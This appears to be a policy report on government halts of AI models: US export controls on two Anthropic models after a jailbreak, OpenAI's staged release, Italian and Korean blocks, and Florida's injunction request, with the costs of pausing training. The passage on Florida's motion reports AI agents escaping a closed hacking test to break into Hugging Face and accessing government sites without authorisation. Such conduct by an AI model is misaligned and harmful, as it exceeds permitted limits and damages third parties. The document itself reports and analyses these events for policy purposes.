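Anthropic kept the weights of the two halted models. Lutnick had restricted who could receive the models but had not told Anthropic to delete them or hand them over. The company restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, which it could not have done without a stored copy.

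The halted model also kept running for some people. During those weeks, Anthropic built and tested a new safeguard for Fable 5, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. This work makes little sense without a working model, and a complete ban on inference would have stopped Anthropic from showing that it had fixed the problem.

Training could also continue. The published wording covers exports and transfers, and American employees who train a model on American servers are doing neither. Anthropic trained at least one model during the halt, because the new safeguard was itself a small AI model. The same reading would let American staff keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in their work, but Anthropic did not disclose in either public statement whether they did.

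The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, and many of the company's foreign-born workers needed that access for their jobs, according to Axios. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted foreign employees for Mythos 5, but they stayed barred from Fable 5 until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. This ban was the order's only direct effect on Anthropic's internal work, and it depended on employees' immigration status, so a developer that employed only US citizens would have lost only its customers.

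### How cloud platforms and customers responded

Lutnick's letter went only to Anthropic, so Anthropic had to get the resellers to act. Amazon posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". A copy on the outage-tracking site IsDown, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), is time-stamped 1:26 a.m. on 13 June. That is probably Universal Time, which would mean Amazon posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. on 12 June in Washington, about four hours after the letter.

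GitHub also suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, throughout Copilot, its coding assistant for editors, phones and the web, and apologised for the disruption (GitHub, 2026). None of these companies tried to keep the model running for its own American customers. They had little reason to, because a national security order was in force and their supplier was asking them to stop. The halt might have taken longer if a reseller with its own copy of the weights had disagreed with Anthropic about what the law required.

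Most customers had an obvious fallback in Opus 4.8. People who chose a model from a menu could switch in seconds. Companies with automated systems had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to search for every place where their software could call Fable 5, including settings that automatically adopt a supplier's newest model. The firm also warned that companies might need to check a replacement against their own policies, their promises to customers or industry rules.

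Organisations that used Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems had no equivalent replacement. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt cut short a period in which defenders could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies, but the administration refused.

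Some customers began to plan for another shutdown. Alex Stamos, a security executive, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and setting up open-weight models. The law firm Baker McKenzie recommended that businesses consider integrating more than one model, though it said this could be costly and inefficient. If many customers arrange backups, a future order against one developer will disrupt them less, but it will also do less to reduce the use of powerful AI, because the work will move to another model within minutes.

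### What ended the halt

Nobody published the conditions for lifting the order. On the night of the letter, an administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little about the government's security, but in the talks that followed, officials concentrated on the model's safeguards, which the company could change.

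More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. A US official told Axios that the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged the first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

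The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. He kept the controls on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. That makes sense if the worry was about who could use the model, because the government knew which organisations would have Mythos 5 but could not identify every member of the public who might use Fable 5.

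The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Google Cloud was already selling Sonnet 5 while still telling developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the settlement. The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. Their reported view of the old safeguards is surprising, given the order.

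The 99% figure covers one technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would handle another. Even for that technique, the benefit looks small. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, which was among the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. The user may therefore get the same repair from the older model.

The commitments could matter more than the classifier. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to:

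- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research
- work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard

It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Under the draft, the rating depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

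Outsiders cannot tell which of these things persuaded the government. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited both the safeguards and a commitment to work with officials on releases. The experts' letter, the complaints from allies and the lawsuit may also have helped. At Peach Bottom, the regulator published its evaluation of the company's restart plan, and anyone could compare the plan with the original faults. In Anthropic's case, the public has the company's account and some anonymous briefings.

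### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June because he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

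OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited preview, which it announced on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the same post, it argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The restriction covered all three versions, Sol, Terra and even Luna, the cheapest. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback on them.

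CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" that had led to "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), which does not list them.

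The delay stopped less than the order against Anthropic had. No existing customer lost a service, because GPT-5.6 had not yet been released to the public and OpenAI's older models stayed on sale. OpenAI kept testing the new models and could keep training others. The request also avoided the dispute over what counts as an export. It covered Americans and foreigners alike, and it needed no legal theory because OpenAI complied voluntarily.

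### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires people to get permission before they act and penalises those who act without it. Several critics think the United States acquired one for frontier AI in June. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called it an "informal" regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the fullest case that officials now decide what standard a new model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can have it.

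The White House rejects this. After the report of a green light for GPT-5.6, an official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which makes government testing voluntary. On this view, the action against Anthropic was an unusual use of an old power against one model, and it ended once the company had dealt with the problem.

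Some evidence supports that view. An administration official told Axios in June that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. OpenAI's early talks with officials also count against the idea that the company cooperated only because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

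But the same official added that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which is a permission requirement, at least for the strongest models. Kessler described the penalty in July, and it makes the government's request hard to call voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that developers were now aware that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the process in the executive order.

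"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, but an exaggeration for the rest of the industry. It is also a poor sort of licensing, because an ordinary licensing statute sets out what applicants must prove and how they can appeal. Anthropic had asked for something closer to that. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It also argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a standard to all developers, halt nearly every new release.

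The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy, which would let a president favour one company over another without anyone being able to show it. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting when the order came, so the suspicion of favouritism is understandable. However, the treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials did care about the capability itself.

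The arrangement depends on developers continuing to cooperate. The government's threat rests on a reading of export law that may not survive in court. A company could sue, but it would risk weeks without its best product while a judge considered the case, and so far neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has been willing to take that risk. On 1 September Anthropic put a successor, Fable 5.1, on general sale, and GitHub (2026) announced it to customers with details of pricing and data retention. Anthropic had by then promised officials early access to its most advanced models, but the public could not tell whether anyone in government had cleared this one.

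## How Italy and South Korea blocked ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT unavailable there for four weeks. In early 2025 Italy and South Korea both acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot. Neither country hosts OpenAI or DeepSeek, so neither could send inspectors to the developer's servers or order its staff to switch a model off everywhere. They could at most keep the service out of their own territory, and even that depended largely on the developer's help.

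### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and it lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing their account details and whatever they type, so a ban on processing the data of people in Italy is in effect a ban on serving them.

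A software fault prompted the order. On 20 March it showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that the fault could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) recounts how officials then examined the whole service. They suspected that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for training models on it. They also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, despite setting a minimum of 13.

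The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the company blocked users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It could recognise them by IP address, which gives the rough location of an internet connection. The order covered everyone in Italy, whatever their citizenship, so OpenAI did not face Anthropic's problem of checking nationality.

Blocking Italian users did not resolve the complaint about training, which also concerned people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the internet. OpenAI had already trained its models on that data, and they kept running in other countries. The Garante never required OpenAI to withdraw or retrain them.

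On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, seven of them by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain its training to the public, let people object to the use of their data, and let them correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to ask users their age and stop citing its contract with them as the legal basis for training on their conversations. The other two conditions, a stronger age check and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

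OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met the first seven requirements, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day. Some of OpenAI's measures were weak. The age check relied on users to give their real date of birth. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information, and it offered people a form and an email address.

The Garante let ChatGPT return before settling the remaining conditions, unlike the nuclear regulator at Peach Bottom. In May OpenAI ran its publicity campaign, with newspaper notices and an interview with its chief technology officer, without the required prior agreement from the Garante on the content. The Garante objected strongly and had reserved the right to intervene again, but it left ChatGPT online and took about another year and a half to impose a penalty.

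### The fine and its annulment

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the regulator and had begun training without first identifying a legal basis for it. OpenAI challenged the decision, and a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount.

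The court annulled the penalties on 18 March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point, PPC Land (2026) reported. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country normally answers to that country's authority for its activities across the EU. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. But in February 2024, a month after the Garante opened penalty proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, although the Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date.

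The ruling did not affect the 2023 halt, because OpenAI had challenged only the later penalties. It does make a similar halt harder to repeat, because Ireland would now normally lead any case against OpenAI. However, Article 66 of the GDPR still lets another national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, which would have been long enough for the ChatGPT block.

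### Two actions against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app spread quickly in January 2025, and on 28 January the Garante asked the company how it used personal data. The app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day, Pollina reported in *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had removed the app itself, had no plans to enter the Italian market and was not subject to the GDPR.

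The Garante issued its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), on 30 January. The regulator rejected DeepSeek's argument because people in Italy were plainly using the service. It found that DeepSeek's privacy policy, available only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and that the company stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. It ordered an immediate and "definitive" limit on processing the data of people in Italy.

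The order legally covered every way of using DeepSeek's own service from Italy. In practice, the app's removal from the stores, which came before the order, stopped most new downloads. Officials noted on 30 January that the website still worked and registered users could still log in. La Via Italia reported around the same time that the app still worked for Italians who had already installed it.

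DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy more than ten months later. Another Italian authority, the competition and consumer regulator AGCM, had opened a case over DeepSeek's weak warnings about false answers. On 10 December 2025, its officials used the website to ask the chatbot how it was, and got a reply, to settle a side argument about whether it was a search engine. The decision, AGCM (2025), describes the web chat as accessible from Italy and the app as voluntarily withdrawn.

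AGCM closed its case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings. The promises, set out in AGCM's *PS12942* (2025), include showing terms of use in Italian to anyone with an Italian IP address. DeepSeek could have used the same IP check to block those visitors, as the Garante's order in effect required. Instead, AGCM made DeepSeek's promise to serve Italian users better binding, while the Garante's order banned the processing of their data.

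South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend its app while it changed its practices to comply with Korean law. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February 2025. The commission left the website open and let people who already had the app keep using it, but advised them not to enter personal information.

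In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included what people typed into the chatbot, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek had stopped sending those prompts by then, and the commission recommended that it arrange for the copies already sent to be destroyed. New downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped.

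| | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-store listing | No official app yet | DeepSeek removed it before the order | DeepSeek removed it at the commission's request |
| New downloads | None to stop | Stopped through Italian stores | Stopped through Korean stores for about ten weeks |
| Website | OpenAI blocked it | Covered by the order but still open | Left open |
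| Existing installations | None | Covered by the order but still working | Left working |
| Latest known position | Available since 28 April 2023 | No sign that the order has ended; website open in December 2025 | Downloads available again from 28 April 2025 |

The Italian order against DeepSeek still appears to be in force. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), a summary published in July 2026, lists the limit on DeepSeek without mentioning any end to it. ECC-Net Italia, a consumer advice service, wrote that DeepSeek had returned after making data protection commitments, but that is hard to reconcile with AGCM's later description of the app as withdrawn. The service may have confused DeepSeek with ChatGPT.

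South Korea's request achieved more than Italy's order, even though South Korea asked for less and its request was not binding. DeepSeek wanted to stay in South Korea and changed some of its practices to do so. In Italy it faced possible fines and criminal penalties, but it had no offices outside China, which made it harder to punish. Having no base in the EU also made DeepSeek easier for a national authority to order, because the Garante could act without going through Ireland's regulator.

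### What the ChatGPT block did to programmers

Two economists at Monash University in Australia produced the most detailed evidence on how a national block affects users, by studying programmers on GitHub. Their results changed substantially between two versions of the paper, so the first version alone is misleading.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy to remove influences that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter. Their main measure was whether a user published a release (a packaged version of a program for others to download) on a given day.

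Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release on the first Monday and Tuesday of the block fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The average daily chance was 2.4%, so the relative fall was:

1.2 ÷ 2.4 = 50%

In the economists' data, the fall disappeared over the next three working days. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change, and neither did broader measures of activity, such as the total number of actions on the site. The fall was in one rare kind of output among some of the users, although the economists described it as a 50% fall in output.

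In June 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their earlier paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. This time they measured whether each user had produced any of several kinds of work on a given day, including new code and releases. The estimated effect across all Italian users was a rise of 0.6 percentage points (standard error 0.8), which is indistinguishable from zero.

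The effect differed with experience. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, but the effect then shrank. Users who had joined earlier showed no clear change in overall output but resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks that projects list as "issues". The economists did not find the same pattern when they ran the comparison for the week before the block or the week before Easter 2022.

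They suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by giving them code they could not tell was faulty. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They concede that ChatGPT might instead have been a distraction. They cannot tell which explanation is right, because GitHub's records do not show who used ChatGPT.

The study is good evidence that losing one chatbot for a few days did not stop programming in Italy. It provides little evidence about a longer halt, or one that covers every model, since GitHub's Copilot stayed available throughout, and it covers only public projects. Programmers now rely on far better models for much more of their work, so a similar block today could disrupt their work more than it did in 2023.

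Investors seem to have taken the block more seriously. Shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than those of similar European firms, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, which summarizes a study by four other researchers. Because share prices reflect expectations, the gap could show fear of a long ban or of stricter rules to come, and it does not measure the work lost in those four weeks.

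### Getting around a national block

Users can evade a location-based block by appearing to be in another country. A virtual private network (VPN) lets them do this by sending their traffic through a server abroad. Tor, a free anonymity network, sends it through several volunteers' computers.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs and used Tor without the block. On the first working day, VPN searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's index, where 100 is the peak for the period. Over the week they averaged about 21 points above it. The number of people using Tor through bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, was about 9% above the estimate, while ordinary Tor use barely changed.

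The timing of the VPN searches and Tor use makes it likely that many people were trying to reach ChatGPT, and some must have succeeded. Still, a search for a VPN doesn't prove that someone installed one, and the Tor figures don't show which sites people visited. The economists point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so getting around the block was probably easier at home than at the office.

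The ChatGPT block probably worked on most people while it lasted, because getting around it took extra effort. It did little to stop anyone willing to spend a few minutes setting up a VPN. The DeepSeek actions were even weaker. People in Italy and South Korea who could no longer download the app could still open the website in a browser, and those with suitable computers could run the models themselves, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

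Neither block stopped the developer's work elsewhere. OpenAI kept serving ChatGPT in other countries during the Italian block, and DeepSeek released an improved version of its V3 model in March 2025, while its app was missing from the Korean stores. A national block can still change a service elsewhere if the developer wants to return. OpenAI offered people across the EU its new form for refusing the use of their personal data in training, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* noted, although only Italy had blocked ChatGPT.

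## Florida's request to stop OpenAI training new models

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models unless a third party had approved its safety measures. The request went further than the actions of Italy and South Korea, which had only tried to keep a chatbot away from people in their own countries. No news outlet appears to have reported a hearing or ruling on Florida's request by early December. But Anthropic and OpenAI both interrupted some of their training during 2026, and those interruptions suggest what a court could stop and what would continue.

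### The motion

The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed on 1 June in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman as defendants. It makes ten claims, including negligence, public nuisance and breach of the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also wants damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

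The two sides then spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. By July it was in federal court, and Florida was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge had sent it back by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida filed its motion two weeks later, almost four months after the original lawsuit. By comparison, the Commerce Department's export-control letter took two Anthropic models offline in an evening.

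Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would last until the court decided the whole case. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists what it would require of OpenAI:

- develop no new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- collect no data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
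- stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and curb its human-like manner, including its use of "I"

Only the first item concerns training. OpenAI could meet the others by changing the product and its advertising, much as it did to get ChatGPT back into Italy.

News reports describe that first item differently. Stan refers to "new AI models". Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reposts an Ars Technica article, says Florida wants to stop OpenAI from continuing to develop a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without "third-party approved safety guardrails". The first wording might let OpenAI keep improving its existing models, but the second would not. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says the order would bind Altman as well as the company.

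Florida's evidence is mostly about AI agents that got out of control. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The motion also cites attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

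The motion also quotes Paul Christiano, who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" as he joined OpenAI's board in September, and cites an open letter from about 1,300 employees of AI companies. Florida writes that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

That line overstates what the industry asked for. Perez notes that the employees wanted an international capacity to pace automated AI development. Altman endorsed a proposal in September from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development, as did the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind. They were all asking for companies to slow down together, whereas Florida's order would stop OpenAI while its rivals kept training. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Axios that the company wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

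### The suit against five developers

On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. Like Florida, the nonprofits cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack.

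The nonprofits' suit would treat the five competitors alike. It also has a stronger basis for jurisdiction, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, and a company can always be sued in its home state. Florida has to connect its claims to what OpenAI does in Florida.

The nonprofits are also in a weaker position than a state attorney general because a private claimant under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation could meet this test by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it was challenging. Public Citizen may therefore qualify, but the companies will probably contest this before the case reaches the question of training, and the lawsuit doesn't stop anything in the meantime. Even a complete victory would leave Chinese developers, and every American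 company the nonprofits did not sue, free to continue.

### What a judge would have to find

Judges rarely grant this kind of order before trial. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while Elon Musk's lawsuit continued. She instead offered Musk a faster schedule for his main claims, which is a common alternative to stopping the defendant. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) sets out the federal test she applied: the claimant must be likely to win the case and must face irreparable injury in the meantime, the balance of fairness must favour the claimant, and the order must serve the public interest.

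Florida's courts apply a similar test and also ask whether money paid later would be an adequate remedy. The state has some advantages over Musk. Florida's consumer protection and nuisance statutes both let the attorney general seek injunctions, and courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove irreparable harm when a statute gives the government that power.

The consumer protection claim fits the requests about ChatGPT much better than the request about training. If OpenAI misled parents about safety, a judge can order it to stop. A model in training has no customers and has not yet been advertised in Florida. An injunction should go no further than needed to deal with the violation, so Florida would have to explain why stopping false statements about one product requires halting work on another.

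Florida therefore needs the public nuisance claim, under which a court can stop an activity that endangers the community even if no customer is involved. In its motion, Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man". Nuisance law developed around problems like polluted water and noisy premises, and American courts have disagreed about extending it to products. In 2001 a Florida appeals court rejected a county's nuisance claim against gun makers, partly because the makers had no control over the guns after selling them. That precedent might hurt OpenAI more than it helps, because OpenAI controls the servers on which it runs its models and test agents.

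Irreparable harm is harder for Florida to show. Florida cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of models misbehaving. But Walker and Lotz point out that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. Florida replies that an agent hasn't shut down a power grid "yet". The usual test is whether serious harm is likely before the trial, which is poorly suited to a harm that may be unlikely in any given month but would be enormous. A cautious judge could reasonably decide that this is a question for a legislature.

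Shortly before Florida filed, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. OpenAI could argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. Florida could reply that the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and that ordering it to continue the pause would burden it very little.

Florida's courts clearly have authority over a chatbot that Florida's children use, but their authority over its training is less clear, because OpenAI is in San Francisco and its best-known training site is in Texas. The company could argue that the training has too little to do with Florida, and that one state cannot regulate an industry nationwide. It could also try to weaken the connection by withdrawing ChatGPT from Florida, as it did from Italy. If the judge still granted the order, OpenAI could appeal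 at once and ask for it to be suspended during the appeal.

### Stopping a run and starting it again

If a court ordered OpenAI to stop a training run, the engineering would be fairly simple. A run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors, and share the results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. If one chip fails, thousands of others may have to wait for it, so sudden stops are routine. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

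Engineers would obey an order by telling the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines, to end the training job. In an orderly stop, the program finishes its current step, saves a checkpoint and exits.

A checkpoint contains more than the model's weights. It also records the running averages that help the program to set the size of each update, as well as how far the run has got through its data and its schedule. A common arrangement needs about 14 bytes for each weight, so a checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up:

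1 trillion × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

The saved checkpoint would fit on a single large hard drive. To resume training, engineers load it onto a suitable set of machines, run a few steps and check that the model's error rate matches the earlier record. If a court orders a developer to "stop training" without addressing checkpoints, the order only suspends the run.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, has more parts to stop. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and a grader scores each attempt before the weights change. Ending the training job loses the unfinished attempts, which matters little. But the simulated tasks may run on separate machines, which engineers would also have to shut down. If an agent has got out onto the internet, it may have left programs or messages elsewhere, and shutting down the machines wouldn't undo what it had already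 done.

### The cost of a halt

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each costs $2.50 an hour, an illustrative price for renting a chip and the equipment around it. Leaving them all idle for a day would cost:

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 = $6 million

If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop wastes at most an hour of work:

100,000 × $2.50 × 1 = $250,000

On average it would waste half of that, because the stop could come at any point in the hour. Waiting would cost far more than the lost computation. A two-week halt would leave $84 million of chip time unused. That is a little over 1% of OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June, which was $6.7 billion according to investors' figures in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

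Even $84 million is probably too high, because a developer would use the chips for other work. 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reported that when OpenAI paused some training in August, it moved researchers and computing power to safety research and monitoring. A developer could also use the chips to serve customers. The larger cost is delay, which is hard to estimate. If competitors keep training, a developer that stops for three months may find that its next model is already out of date when released.

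Florida's condition would also raise OpenAI's computing costs after training resumed. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models during training and testing adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored model uses to produce its outputs. Developers can afford that, but the expense gives them a reason to dispute how much monitoring a "third-party approved" guardrail needs.

### What an order would leave running

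A Florida injunction must describe in reasonable detail the acts it forbids, without referring to another document. "New AI models" would be a poor description because OpenAI could take a model it already sells, train it for another three months and release the result as an update. Unless the court defines the term, whether that update is a new model depends on what the company calls it.

A threshold based on computing power looks more precise. California's law on frontier AI applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, that is, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Assume that each of the 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹, so they would reach the threshold in:

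10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the threshold applied to each run separately, the developer could stay under it by training for four weeks, saving a checkpoint, and starting a "second" run from there. California's definition prevents this by counting later training of the same model towards the total. Small experiments would still fall below the threshold. A developer with 1,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach it, but could test an idea in a few days and later use it in a much larger run.

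The following table compares two possible orders, the second of which counts each run on its own.

| Activity | Order against "new models" | Order against any run above 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of a large model | Stops | Stops if the run is large enough |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Continues if the developer can call it an update | Continues below the threshold |
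| Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples | Continues if the developer can call it an update | Almost always continues |
| Producing training data with an existing model | Continues | Continues, because it is not training |
| Small experiments | Unclear, since few of them lead to a release | Continue |

The fourth row could matter a great deal because, under either order, OpenAI could spend the halt preparing better training data. Developers use existing models to write practice problems, solve them and grade the answers, then train the next model on the results. OpenAI would lose time on the training run but might need a shorter run afterwards.

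A court could instead prohibit "all training of any model." That would close most of the gaps but also stop the safety repairs Florida wants. Exempting safety work would reopen some gaps, because the techniques that teach a model to follow instructions also make it more useful to customers.

### How developers have paused their own training

OpenAI paused only part of its training in August. By 18 August, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that day, attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

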